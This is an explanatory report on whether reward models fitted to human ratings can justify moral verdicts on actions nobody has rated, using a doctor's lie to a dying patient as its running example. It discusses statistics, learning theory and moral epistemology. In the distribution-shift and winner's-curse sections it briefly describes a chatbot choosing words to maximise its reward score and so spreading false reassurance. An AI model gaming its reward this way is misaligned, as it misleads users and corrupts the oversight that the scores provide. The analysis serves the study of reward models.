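# Can learned value models justify judgements about untried actions?

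## What it means to judge an action nobody has tried

A value model is a function fitted to human judgements. People rate descriptions of actions, or say which of two they prefer, and a training procedure adjusts the function until its scores agree with most of their judgements. The function can then score any action described in words, including actions nobody has judged. AI developers call such functions reward models and use them in place of human raters when training chatbots, because chatbots produce far more text than people could rate. This makes sense only if the scores mean something for actions outside the training data. An untried action, in this report, is one that appears in none of the rated cases. Whether a score can give good reason to believe that such an action would be right or wrong is partly a question about statistics and partly one about moral knowledge.

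People have long made moral judgements about actions they never took. They wonder, for instance, whether it would have been wrong to break a promise they kept. Researchers now put similar questions to machines. *Moral Stories* is a collection of short scenarios, each with a sentence stating a social norm, an action that follows it and one that violates it. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) removed the sentence stating the norm before asking reward models to score the two actions. Real situations seldom come with a stated norm, and the test was whether the models would favour the acceptable action without one.

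Suppose a company has trained a value model on ratings of many thousands of conversations between doctors and patients. Raters gave doctors higher scores for explaining a diagnosis clearly and breaking bad news gently, and lower scores for hurrying. No doctor in these conversations deceives a patient. Someone now asks the model to score a case in which a patient with a few weeks to live asks whether the treatment is working. The doctor knows that it is not, expects the truth to cause serious distress, and tells the patient that it is. Suppose the model gives this a low score. It would return a score for any conversation, so what would justify relying on this one?

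There is no agreed answer that would settle the matter. Stokke's *Paternalistic Lying and Deception* lists the doctor who lies to keep a patient from severe depression as a standard example of paternalism, which is roughly interference with people for their own good. Absolutists hold that no lie is ever morally justified, while anti-absolutists hold that some are. An absolutist would agree with the low score, but for reasons that don't depend on the ratings.

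"Entitle" is a word about justification, which means having good enough grounds for a belief. Justification differs from truth, and moral knowledge requires both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* gives a rough account of such knowledge as justified true moral belief. Someone who judged the doctor's lie by tossing a coin might reach the correct verdict but would have no justification for believing it. A person can also have excellent grounds for a false belief. So a value model could score the lie correctly without giving anyone a reason to trust the score. Whether there is such a reason depends on how the score connects to the ratings, and on how the ratings connect to right and wrong.

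### Approval and rightness

A low score might support two claims. The approval claim is that the raters would disapprove of the doctor's lie if they saw it. The rightness claim is that the lie is wrong.

The approval claim is a prediction about people, so we can check it by asking them. *Lay attitudes toward deception in medicine* (Pugh, Kahane and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar survey, though it was not about machines. It recruited 200 Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and had them rate the conduct of doctors in short stories on a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). In one story, an 85-year-old woman has terminal cancer and her family asks the doctor not to tell her. 84% of the respondents rated lying to her as unacceptable, and 7% rated it as acceptable. A value model that gave the doctor's lie a low score would have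 correctly predicted most of these respondents' ratings.

The model might have predicted other people's judgements badly. Doctors and patients in Bangladesh, interviewed for *Disclosure of true medical information*, said that deception is sometimes all right because it spares the patient further anxiety. The wording of the question matters too. Pugh and colleagues asked only what was acceptable, and they caution that respondents may not have thought the most acceptable course was the morally best one, or the one they would prefer. All their stories were also about a third person, and they suspect that people more readily approve of deceiving somebody else. A claim that people would approve of an action is therefore incomplete without details of who the raters are and what they are asked.

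The rightness claim is of a different kind. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) note that "values" can mean what people regard as desirable, which can be studied by observation, or ethical principles, which they think observation alone cannot supply. Their best example is the Moral Machine, a website that has collected more than 30 million responses to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Other researchers used the responses to infer how much weight people in a region put on saving, for example, a young person rather than an old one. Kim and colleagues accept the result as a summary of cultural preferences, but they object when a designer takes it as a guide to how a car ought to behave, because a culture that cared less about some minority would build that indifference into its cars.

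One difficulty is that ratings carry little information about why people gave them. *The Specification Trap* (2025) notes that a person who picks option A over option B may be expressing a deep ethical commitment, a passing whim, conformity, a misunderstanding of the options, or an attempt to steer the AI's later behaviour. All of these look the same in the data. Inferring that an action is right from people's approval of it therefore requires a further premise linking the two. Kim and colleagues consider the bluntest such premise, that machines ought to reflect the preferences and values we observe in humans, and reject it because humans regularly behave badly and whole societies have condoned slavery. A weaker premise, that people's moral judgements are fallible evidence of what is right, would provide the link if it were true, but it needs its own argument.

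### Three ways for an action to be new

Even the approval claim relies on induction, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* gives an example from David Hume. Bread of a certain appearance has always nourished me, so I expect the next similar piece to nourish me, and I may also conclude that bread of this sort is generally nourishing. The first conclusion, like a score on the doctor's lie, is about a single case, while the second is about a whole kind. Such a score need not be certain. An older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also called *The Problem of Induction*, gives a form of the inference that suits ratings: some proportion of the observed Fs have been Gs, this new thing is an F, so it is probable (to that degree) that it is a G.

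All of this depends on what counts as "similar". We can easily recognise bread that looks like the last loaf, but it is much harder to tell which rated conversations the doctor's lie resembles, and the answer varies with what the training data happen to contain.

The lie might be a near case, one much like cases that people have rated. Suppose the data include many doctors who give the outline of a grim diagnosis and leave the rest for the patient to ask about. A doctor who goes on to say something false has gone further in the same direction, but how much further is disputed. Cox and Fritz (2016), in *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies*, argue that a doctor who deliberately keeps relevant facts from a patient does something morally on a par with lying. The respondents of Pugh and colleagues seem to have disagreed when judging a specific case. For the woman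 with cancer, 70% accepted telling her the basic truth and leaving room for questions, while 7% accepted a lie. Yet when the same people considered in the abstract whether it is worse to deceive with false information or with true but misleading information, a little over four in ten called the two morally equivalent. Actions that are close in wording or behaviour may therefore differ in moral status, and people's own sense of what is close depends on how the question is presented.

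The lie might instead combine familiar features in a new way. Suppose the data include patients who lie to their doctors about drinking, which raters marked down, and doctors who choose their words to spare a patient distress, which raters marked up, but no doctor who lies to spare a patient distress. It is natural to think about such a case in terms of pro tanto reasons, which count for or against an action but can be outweighed. *Reasons for Action* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) gives the example of a joke that is funny, which is a reason to tell it, but will embarrass someone, which is a reason not to. What one ought to do depends on which reason outweighs the other. If deception always counts against an action and sparing distress always counts for it, each with a steady weight, then we can learn a good deal about the combination from ratings of the separate features.

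Some philosophers, known as holists about reasons, deny that reasons are so steady. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses humour as one example. The fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it in one setting, a reason against making it in another, and no reason at all in a third. Whether or not reasons vary in this way, people's ratings do. Among the respondents of Pugh and colleagues, 47.5% found it acceptable to tell the woman with cancer the full truth, while 95.5% found it acceptable to tell a man that he had motor neurone disease, a fatal illness with a slower course. The two stories differ in both the illness and the family's request for silence, so we can't tell which difference affected the ratings. But a model that had learned a single fixed weight for "tells the full truth" would have got at least one of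 them badly wrong.

An untried action is hardest to judge when it has a feature that no rated case has. Suppose that nobody in any of the rated conversations, doctor or patient, ever says anything they believe to be false. The ratings then contain no information about deception as such. The model's score for the doctor's lie must come from other features of the conversation, such as a calm tone and a relieved patient, and from anything the model learned before it saw the ratings. "The treatment is working" is good reassurance when it is true, and a doctor who lies uses the same words. A model whose training gave it no reason to distinguish the two might score the lie as good reassurance too.

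### Supervenience, generalisations and principles

One link between old and new cases does hold almost without dispute. Moral properties supervene on non-moral ones, which means that two actions cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* explains the idea with a bank manager who wrongly embezzles a client's money. Hold fixed the sum, the method, the client's trust, the consequences and so on, and it seems there could not be a second action exactly like the first except that it was right. (Philosophers dispute what exactly belongs among the facts to hold fixed, but the basic thought is common ground.)

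Supervenience gives only limited help in judging the doctor's lie. It guarantees that a perfect duplicate of a rated case has the same moral status, but an untried action always differs from the rated cases in some way. Supervenience does not imply that a small non-moral difference makes only a small moral difference. For example, a doctor who lies by saying "the treatment is working" may differ from an honest colleague who says the same thing only in the test result each has read.

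To carry a verdict to new cases, we need something more general. A moral generalisation is a statement that all or most actions of some non-moral kind have some moral status, such as "most lies that doctors tell their patients are wrong". A moral principle is a generalisation that also explains why particular actions are right or wrong, or holds for possible actions as well as actual ones. Imagine that every doctor who ever lied to a patient did so to hide a mistake. "Doctors' lies to patients are wrong" might then be true of every lie so far, but only because each lie concealed a mistake, so we couldn't use it to judge a lie that spares a dying patient distress.

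Supervenience by itself does not supply principles either. If we joined complete non-moral descriptions of every wrong action with "or", we would have a true generalisation. But particularists, who doubt that morality needs principles, and generalists, who think it does, agree that this would not count as a principle, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing. Principles can also serve more than one purpose. A standard explains what makes actions right or wrong, while a guide helps someone decide what to do. For example, "buy low and sell high" explains success on the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful to an investor.

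People might come to know moral principles by induction from cases. The other traditional answer is that they know some of them a priori, that is, by thought alone, without depending on observation for support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* illustrates the contrast with pairs of sentences. A person might be justified in believing "It is wrong to punish the innocent" just by understanding it, whereas "People who are unjustly punished often become resentful" requires evidence about people. An a priori belief need not be innate, since a person may need experience to learn what punishment is. It is also fallible. Someone who finds it obvious that punishing an innocent person is always wrong may later think of a case where doing so would save many other innocent people from the same fate, and lose the justification.

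### Mill's two schools

In the first chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill contrasts two schools of ethics, the "intuitive" and the "inductive". According to the intuitive school, moral principles are evident a priori, and anyone who understands the terms will assent to them (an idea philosophers now discuss as self-evidence). According to the inductive school, right and wrong are questions of observation and experience, just as truth and falsehood are. Mill adds that the two schools recognise largely the same moral laws but differ over the evidence for them and the source of their authority.

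Mill says both schools also agree that the morality of a particular action is "not a question of direct perception, but of the application of a law". Some people believe in a moral sense, but Mill claims that every serious thinker among them has given up the idea that it detects right and wrong in particular cases as the eye detects colour. In their view, it supplies general principles, which we apply by reasoning. In the case of the dying patient, a follower of either school would look for a law about deception and ask whether it covers this lie. If that law conflicted with one about sparing people suffering, Mill thinks there should be either one fundamental principle underlying both or a settled order of precedence between them.

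A value model fits neither description neatly. It learns from experience, as the inductive school would want, but the experience consists of people's verdicts, whereas Mill's own theory makes right and wrong depend on how actions affect happiness. Mill does use something like ratings in his second chapter, where he holds that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer, apart from any feeling that they ought to prefer it. This is a pairwise comparison much like those in a reward model's training data, except that it ranks pleasures rather than actions and Mill accepts only judges who have experienced both. More importantly, a value model can learn from ratings and then score the doctor's lie without anyone stating a law. Mill thought no serious moralist would judge a case that way, though Aristotle had written that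 in ethics "judgment depends on perception", and present-day particularists have taken up the idea.

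## How a value model scores an action nobody has rated

A value model uses a function fitted to people's judgements instead of a law about deception. How that function is fitted matters, because many functions match the same judgements, and some of them give the doctor's lie different scores.

### From judgements to scores

Chatbot developers mostly rely on preferences between two answers rather than numerical ratings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that a rater who can't tell whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still be confident that it is better than another answer. Even when raters use a scale from 1 to 5, developers most commonly keep only the fact that one answer scored higher, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Meta also used the size of the difference for Llama 2, but dropped it for Llama 3 because the benefit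 had shrunk.

The standard way to turn preferences into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each action has a score, r, and that only the gap between two scores affects which action a rater will prefer:

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. For a probability of 75%, exp(−gap) must be 1/3, so the gap is ln 3 (the natural logarithm of 3), or about 1.10. For a probability of 90%, the gap is ln 9, or about 2.20.

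Training infers the scores from the raters' preferences. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With a gap of 1.10 in favour of A, the penalty is 0.29 if the rater picks A and 1.39 if the rater picks B. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the average penalty. If three in four raters pick A, the gap that minimises it is ln 3, or about 1.10.

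Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to the formula: every answer has a fixed underlying value, each rater perceives it with some personal bias, and the differences between these biases follow a particular bell-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, the gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably raters agree, which may have little to do with how much is at stake. If 99% of raters prefer a polite doctor to a rude one, but they split evenly over whether to lie to a dying patient, the first gap would be about 4.6 and the second would be zero.

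Scores fitted to comparisons also have no natural zero. If we add 5 to every score, the gaps between scores stay the same, and so do the predictions. Chatbot developers usually have raters compare answers to the same prompt, so we could even add 5 to the scores for one prompt's answers and leave another's unchanged without affecting the predictions for those comparisons. A score of −3 for the doctor's lie therefore doesn't by itself mean that the model classes the lie as wrong. To set a score below which actions count as wrong, developers need more than comparisons, such as a rating scale with a meaningful midpoint or a reference action whose score they set to zero.

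### Stored values and functions over features

The simplest value model is a table with one score for each action. Tables work well when the same items keep coming up. Sun and colleagues mention a public leaderboard that ranked 130 language models using more than 1.7 million comparisons. A table also supports some inferences about comparisons that nobody made. If raters prefer A to B by three to one, and B to C by three to one, the gap between the scores of A and C is 2.20, so raters should prefer A to C by nine to one. Real preferences need not multiply like this. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry formula fits exactly only when the odds do multiply. Otherwise, with enough data, training settles on the closest approximation that the formula allows.

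But a table has no entry for an action that appears in no comparison. In *Models of morality* (2013), the psychologist Molly Crockett addresses a similar problem in people. She proposes that moral judgement draws partly on a system that stores the values of actions from past rewards and punishments, and partly on one that works out what an action would lead to. Most people have never committed a serious act of violence, so they can't have learned its value from doing it. Crockett suggests that they might learn the value by watching others, or that the forward-looking system might supply it by simulating the act.

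A value model can score an action nobody has rated because it scores the action's features rather than the action itself. Sports analysts similarly estimate a new team's strength from its players and funding. For text, the features are usually an embedding, which is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a passage. Similar passages tend to get similar embeddings. Training fits a function from embeddings to scores, and that function returns a number for any passage, even one that doesn't describe an action.

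Because a learned reward function can score any action, even an untried one, we can use its scores to find out what it rewards. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) takes this approach. In its illustration, a car that drives straight ahead gets +4 and an imagined alternative in which it swerves gets +2, which suggests that the function penalises swerving or getting close to the next lane. We could likewise change one detail of the doctor's conversation to see how it affects the score, but this wouldn't tell us whether that detail should affect it.

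### Scoring an action by its results

So far the score has depended on a description of the action, but one may instead want it to depend on the action's consequences. The review *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* illustrates the difference with two reasons for honesty, "I don't lie because lying is wrong" and "If I lie, it will cause the person harm". Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, likewise distinguish moral standards for actions from those for states of affairs. They note that the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, can depend on the starting situation, the action and the resulting situation.

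If results matter, scoring an untried action requires predicting its results as well as valuing them. Suppose we value a doctor's lie at +2 if the patient never finds out and at −6 if he does. With a 10% chance of discovery, the expected score is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 6 = +1.2. With a 40% chance, it is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 6 = −1.2. Someone with entirely correct values would still get the sign wrong if they put the chance of discovery at 10% when it was really 40%. Accurate predictions also wouldn't correct the score if someone misjudged how bad it is for the patient to discover the lie.

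A description of an action can include a prediction that is easy to miss. "The doctor lies, and the patient spends his last weeks in peace" includes a prediction about the lie's effect, and a value model will score the sentence without checking whether that prediction is likely to be true. Raters may also make their own predictions, and give a lie a lower score only because they expect the patient to find out.

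### A missing combination

Even when people agree on how to describe an action and know its results, the existing ratings may not determine its score. For example, a model might describe a doctor's conversation with a patient by two features, whether the doctor deceives the patient and whether the conversation spares the patient serious distress. An ordinary visit with neither feature is the reference action and scores 0. Raters give −2 to a deception that spares no distress and +3 to honest comfort that spares serious distress, but nobody has rated a deception that spares serious distress.

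An additive model gives each feature a fixed weight and adds the weights. The three ratings determine both weights, −2 for deceiving and +3 for sparing distress, so the untried deception scores −2 + 3 = +1. Another model might also add an interaction term, which applies only when both features are present. If that term is −4, the untried deception scores −2 + 3 − 4 = −3.

| Action | Rating | Additive model | Model with interaction |
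|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visit | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deception that spares no distress | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Honest comfort that spares serious distress | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Deception that spares serious distress | none | +1 | −3 |

Both models fit every rating perfectly. An interaction of −1 or +10 would fit just as well, because none of the rated actions has both features. More ratings of the same three kinds would make us surer of the weights, but to narrow down the interaction we would need at least one rating of an action with both features.

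The training procedure still settles on one function, often through a built-in preference for small weights. Which function it settles on depends on how we code the features, so the choice isn't neutral. Suppose we code each feature as 1 when present and 0 when absent, and choose the weights with the smallest sum of squares that fit the ratings. The interaction is then zero and the untried deception gets +1. If we code "absent" as −1 instead, the same rule and the same ratings give it a score of 0. Both codings fit the ratings equally well. Whether choosing the additive model can be justified depends on which generalisation the rated cases support, and fitting alone doesn't determine that.

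Pukdee and colleagues define a measure of this kind of gap in the data, which they call connectivity. Roughly, it compares how much two candidate functions can differ on the pairs that raters compared with how much they can differ on the cases we want to score. In our example, the two functions agree on everything rated and differ by 4 on the lie, so connectivity is zero. (The measure also appears in a bound they prove on the model's error.)

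Coverage seems to matter in real datasets too, though the results are less clear-cut. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, then tested them all on comparisons from one of the four, the general-purpose UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback put the better answer first 82% of the time. Models trained on two safety-focused datasets, both with low connectivity to the test, did so 74% and 75% of the time. The remaining dataset had the highest connectivity of the four, but its model reached only 78%, which the researchers attributed to smaller gaps between the dataset's scores. Another reward model had picked the "better" answers, so the percentages measure agreement with that model and only indirectly with people.

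### An early experiment with fifty actions

Some methods use judgements of how similar two actions are instead of a list of features. They score a new action as a weighted sum of the rated actions' scores, with more weight on the actions it most resembles. Suppose for simplicity that the rated actions have nothing in common with one another. If the doctor's lie has a similarity of 0.6 to honest comfort and 0.3 to the deception that spares no distress, its score is 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = +1.2. Swapping the two similarities changes the score to 0.3 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.3, so the verdict depends heavily on who supplies the similarities.

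Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested how much it matters whether the similarities match people's own. They wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, going to a concert with one's daughter, and demanding a private jet from one's community. Twenty people rated each action from 0 (very bad) to 100 (very good), and others rated how similar the actions were to each other. The researchers also obtained similarities from about 20 language models. A simple learning program then used one model's similarities at a time. It trained on 25 actions with feedback based on the human ratings, then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

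The program chose better among the new actions when the language model's similarities were closer to people's. The rank correlation between this closeness and the average morality score of the chosen actions was 0.63. It rose to 0.77 when the researchers counted only the similarities between practised and new actions, which would be expected if the program uses those similarities to extend ratings to new actions. As a control, the researchers tried similarities based on the length of the descriptions. The program then chose an action rated below 50 about 438 times in 1,000, compared with about 18 times in 1,000 when it used people's similarity judgements.

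This is good evidence that a sensible notion of similarity helps, at least when the new actions are of the same general kind as the old ones. Both sets came from one small pool adapted from a collection of examples about justice, and the raters were English speakers in the United States. The program also only had to choose good actions from those offered, which is easier than scoring every action correctly. The task soon became too easy for large language models. When Wynn and colleagues gave the choices directly to nine of them, most averaged fewer than one bad choice. They suspect this is because the models had already been trained extensively to conform to human preferences.

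### What pretraining adds

Today's reward models start with a similar advantage. A reward model usually begins as a language model that has been pretrained to predict a vast amount of text. Developers keep most of this network and add a small final layer that converts the network's internal representation of a passage (a long list of numbers) into a single score. They then train the resulting model on human preferences, as described above.

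The reward model's final layer is typically a weighted sum, but the model can still give the untried deception a score other than the additive answer of +1, because the numbers in the sum may represent features other than "deceives" and "spares distress". One number might be high only for well-meant lies, or for betrayals of trust in general. If raters had marked down other betrayals of trust, a number that is high for betrayals could have acquired a negative weight, and the doctor's lie could get a low score even though nobody had rated anything quite like it.

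Pretraining can supply such features because people have written a great deal about actions that no rater has scored. For example, novels, memoirs and medical ethics textbooks describe doctors lying to dying patients, often with somebody's opinion of the lie. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) cites a growing body of work which finds that pretrained models already have much of the ability they show after further training. One can even skip the fitted score and instruct a language model to judge which of two answers is better.

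So a reward model's score for the lie may draw on much more human judgement than its ratings contain. That is an advantage if the judgements in the text are sound, but nobody selected the writers or asked them all the same question, and the text contains much besides moral judgement. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) warns that a reward model can inherit and amplify signals from the language model that are unrelated to what raters cared about. A doctor's calm tone could be one such signal.

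To see how much comes from pretraining, one can keep the ratings fixed and change the language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* with two families of models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They first had ten existing reward models score every possible one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based ones did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher. The researchers found the same difference in the underlying language models before they were turned into reward models.

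They then trained their own reward models from one small Llama model and one small Gemma model, using the same preference data and settings. The difference between the two was widest at the start. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, it narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped. With more data it narrowed further, and at around 100,000 comparisons it had mostly gone. But reward models based on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Other researchers had trained Llama and Gemma versions of a reward model on more than 630,000 comparisons, and these also still differed clearly, though the training method deliberately preserved more of the original language model.

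The experiments tested mostly single words rather than verdicts on conduct, so they don't show that a model with a leaning towards relationships would score the doctor's comforting lie higher, or that one with a leaning towards individual freedom would favour the patient's right to know. They do suggest comparing two reward models trained on the same ratings but built on different language models. If the two disagree about the lie, the ratings alone did not determine the verdict. Agreement would be harder to interpret, because language models learn from much of the same text and could share its mistakes.

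## What learning theory guarantees about new cases

Two value models can agree about the doctor's lie and both be wrong, so we need some other reason to trust a score. That reason could be the reliability of the method that produced it. In *Precis of "Reliable Reasoning"* (2009), the philosopher Gilbert Harman and the engineer Sanjeev Kulkarni propose that an inductive method is justified if it is reliable, meaning that its conclusions are likely to be correct. They contrast this with reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their methods and beliefs until they fit together. People do reason this way, but they think there is considerable evidence that the results are fragile and unreliable.

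An advantage of their proposal is that we can sometimes prove that a method is reliable. The proofs use statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began to develop in the Soviet Union in the 1960s. Under certain assumptions, we can use the theory to prove a limit on how often a rule learned from rated cases will go wrong on new ones, but an untried action may not meet those assumptions.

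### A limited class of rules

The theory represents each case as a point in a feature space, with one dimension for each feature. A probability distribution governs which cases come up and how raters label them. For simplicity, suppose the only labels are "wrong" and "not wrong", and count an error whenever a rule's label differs from the raters'. The rule with the lowest possible error rate is called the Bayes rule. Nobody knows the distribution or the Bayes rule, so we have to learn a rule from a sample of labelled cases.

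The simplest method is to choose the rule that makes the fewest errors on the sample. This works only if we limit the rules we choose from. If we allow every possible rule, some rules that fit the sample perfectly will label a new case wrong and others won't. We saw this with the doctor's lie when we allowed an interaction of any size.

VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures how much freedom a class of rules has to fit data. A class "shatters" a set of cases if, however we label those cases, some rule in the class fits the labels. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Suppose we describe conversations by whether the patient wants to know the prognosis and whether the doctor tells him, which gives four kinds of conversation. An additive rule labels an action wrong if its additive score falls below some cutoff. Additive rules can fit any labelling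 of three of the four kinds, but they can't fit the labelling on which it is wrong to tell a patient who doesn't want to know, wrong not to tell one who does, and fine to do as the patient wishes. So the VC dimension of additive rules is 3. Adding an interaction term raises it to 4, because the rules can then fit any labelling of all four kinds.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that if a class of rules has finite VC dimension, the error rate of the best-fitting rule approaches that of the best rule in the class as the sample grows, whatever the distribution. We can also calculate in advance how many cases we need. But the best rule in the class may be a poor one. Suppose the four kinds of conversation are equally common and raters always approve of doing as the patient wishes. The best additive rule gets one of the four kinds wrong, so more ratings can't bring its error rate below 25%.

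We could instead start with simple rules and allow more complex ones when they fit the data sufficiently better. Harman and Kulkarni describe one such method, structural risk minimisation, whose error rate eventually approaches that of the Bayes rule. However, we can no longer calculate in advance how many cases it will take to get close.

### How many ratings are enough?

When a class contains a finite number of rules, the calculation is short. The lecture slides *Learning via Uniform Convergence* start from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its true value. Take one rule, chosen in advance, and m rated cases. The chance that the rule's observed error rate differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2mε²). If there are |H| rules, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most |H|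 times as large. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to have

m = ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

Suppose there are 2^20 (about a million) rules, and we set both ε and δ to 0.05. The logarithm is about 17.55 and 2ε² is 0.005, so m is roughly 3,500. If one of the rules makes no errors on that many rated cases, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most 5%. If no rule is perfect and we want the best-fitting rule's true error rate to be within 5 percentage points of the lowest in the class, about 14,000 cases are enough. Computer scientists call a rule learned with such a guarantee "probably approximately correct", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* credits Harman with introducing the idea to philosophers.

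Doubling the number of rules adds only about 140 cases to the number required, but the number of functions a neural network can compute is enormous. A network with a billion adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, could in principle represent 2 to the power of 16 billion functions. The formula then requires about 2.2 trillion rated cases. In a symposium on Harman and Kulkarni's book (Abstracta, *Special Issue III*, 2009), the statistician Glenn Shafer complains that such guarantees require "cosmic sample sizes" and so have little to do with why successful methods work.

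Developers can avoid this problem by testing a finished model on rated cases that they kept out of training. The test checks only one rule, so |H| is 1 and about 740 cases are enough, however large the model is. A company could use such a test to get good evidence that its value model agrees with raters on 95% of ordinary conversations between doctors and patients.

That would still be a claim about an average, and the doctor's lie could be one of the 5%. It would also support only a claim about approval, not rightness. Harman and Kulkarni face a similar difficulty when Shafer asks how the theory could help a juror. They reply that we would need verdicts already labelled as correct or incorrect to apply it, and they wonder whether experienced judges could provide the labels.

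### When the new cases are different

These guarantees all assume that the rated cases and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Shafer traces doubts about this assumption to 1703, when Jacob Bernoulli told Leibniz that past deaths could show how likely a young person was to outlive an old one. Leibniz replied that new diseases might appear, and that no number of observed deaths limits what can happen later. Harman and Kulkarni answer that some tasks, such as reading handwritten zip codes, come close enough to meeting the assumption, and that the theory still works well if conditions change slowly.

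Untried actions are a harder case than zip codes. People may have left an action untried because they thought it was wrong, in which case the ratings will contain few actions like it. The way we use the scores can also change which cases come up. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson (2008), in their review of *Reliable Reasoning*, point out that nicotine-stained clothes are a good predictor of lung cancer, but a rule based on them would fail if the government introduced a laundry policy, because washing the clothes breaks the link between stains and smoking. Similarly, a value model might learn that doctors who leave patients reassured have usually behaved well. If a chatbot then chooses its words to get high scores, false reassurance may become more common, and reassurance may no longer be a sign of good behaviour.

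We can calculate how much a change in the mix of cases could raise the error rate. Suppose no kind of case is more than B times as frequent among the new cases as it was in training. Each kind then contributes at most B times as much to the error rate, so the new error rate is at most B times the old one. With B = 10, an error rate of 5% could become 50%. This would happen if, for example, deceptions made up 5% of the training cases and 50% of the new ones, and the model was wrong about every deception and right about everything else. If its errors were spread evenly over all kinds of case, the rate would stay at 5%. We can't tell from the training error rate which situation we are in.

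If a kind of case never occurred in training, no finite B exists, so there is no bound. For example, if the training data contained no lies that spare a dying patient distress, a model could be wrong about all such lies even if it was right about every kind of conversation it was trained on.

Shafer notes that some methods predict well even when the mix of cases changes, as long as the relation between the features and the labels stays fairly stable. For example, if deception carries about the same weight in every case, a model could apply the weight it learned from lies about drinking to the case of the dying patient. But the model must have learned that relation first, and its error rate on ordinary conversations doesn't show that it has.

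### Choosing the highest score

When we use a value model to search for good actions, we also tend to overestimate the one we choose. Suppose we score 1,000 equally good actions, and each score differs from the true value by an independent random error with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The average score will be about right, but the highest will be too high, because it belongs to the action with the largest positive error. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates the expected maximum of n such errors as (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is 3.24 for 1,000 actions and 4.87 for a million.

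Decision analysts know this effect as the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It is weaker when the options really differ. With three equally good options the overstatement is 0.85 on average, and with true values spaced 1 apart it falls to 0.54. (The original paper gave 0.22 for the latter, but Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007.)

Picking the top-scoring action is still worthwhile if some actions are better than others. Under the assumptions in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026), half of the top scorer's advantage over the average is real if true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1. Among 1,000 actions, the winner would score about 4.6 above average and be about 2.3 better than average. In the paper's experiments, language models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, keeping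 a new version if it scored higher on a small set of test questions. The final score exceeded accuracy on fresh questions by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256.

More data reduces random error, but other kinds of error matter too. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated assigning refugees to cities in a setting where no way of assigning people could improve on chance. A standard method still predicted that its chosen assignments would raise employment by around 60%. They also show mathematically that large false gains can occur even when the model is accurate, stable and well calibrated on past data, and researchers use separate data to choose a policy and to evaluate it.

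One cause is a preference for small weights, as in the previous section's example, which pulls estimates towards zero where data are scarce. If an untried action should score −3 but this pull raises its score to −0.5, a search for high scores may select it over a familiar action that should score −1. Bastani and colleagues discuss a better test that uses only past cases in which people happened to take the action the new policy recommends, but no such cases exist for an untried action.

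### Coverage and pessimism

Theorists use "coverage" to describe how well a set of data supports conclusions about other cases. Pukdee's connectivity, discussed earlier, is one measure of it. *OPRIDE* (2026) uses the largest ratio, among candidate functions, of squared error on the new cases to squared error on the data. If the largest ratio is 4, each function's squared error on the new cases is at most four times its squared error on the data. In our example of the missing combination, at least one of the two models must be wrong about the lie despite having no error on the data, so the ratio is infinite.

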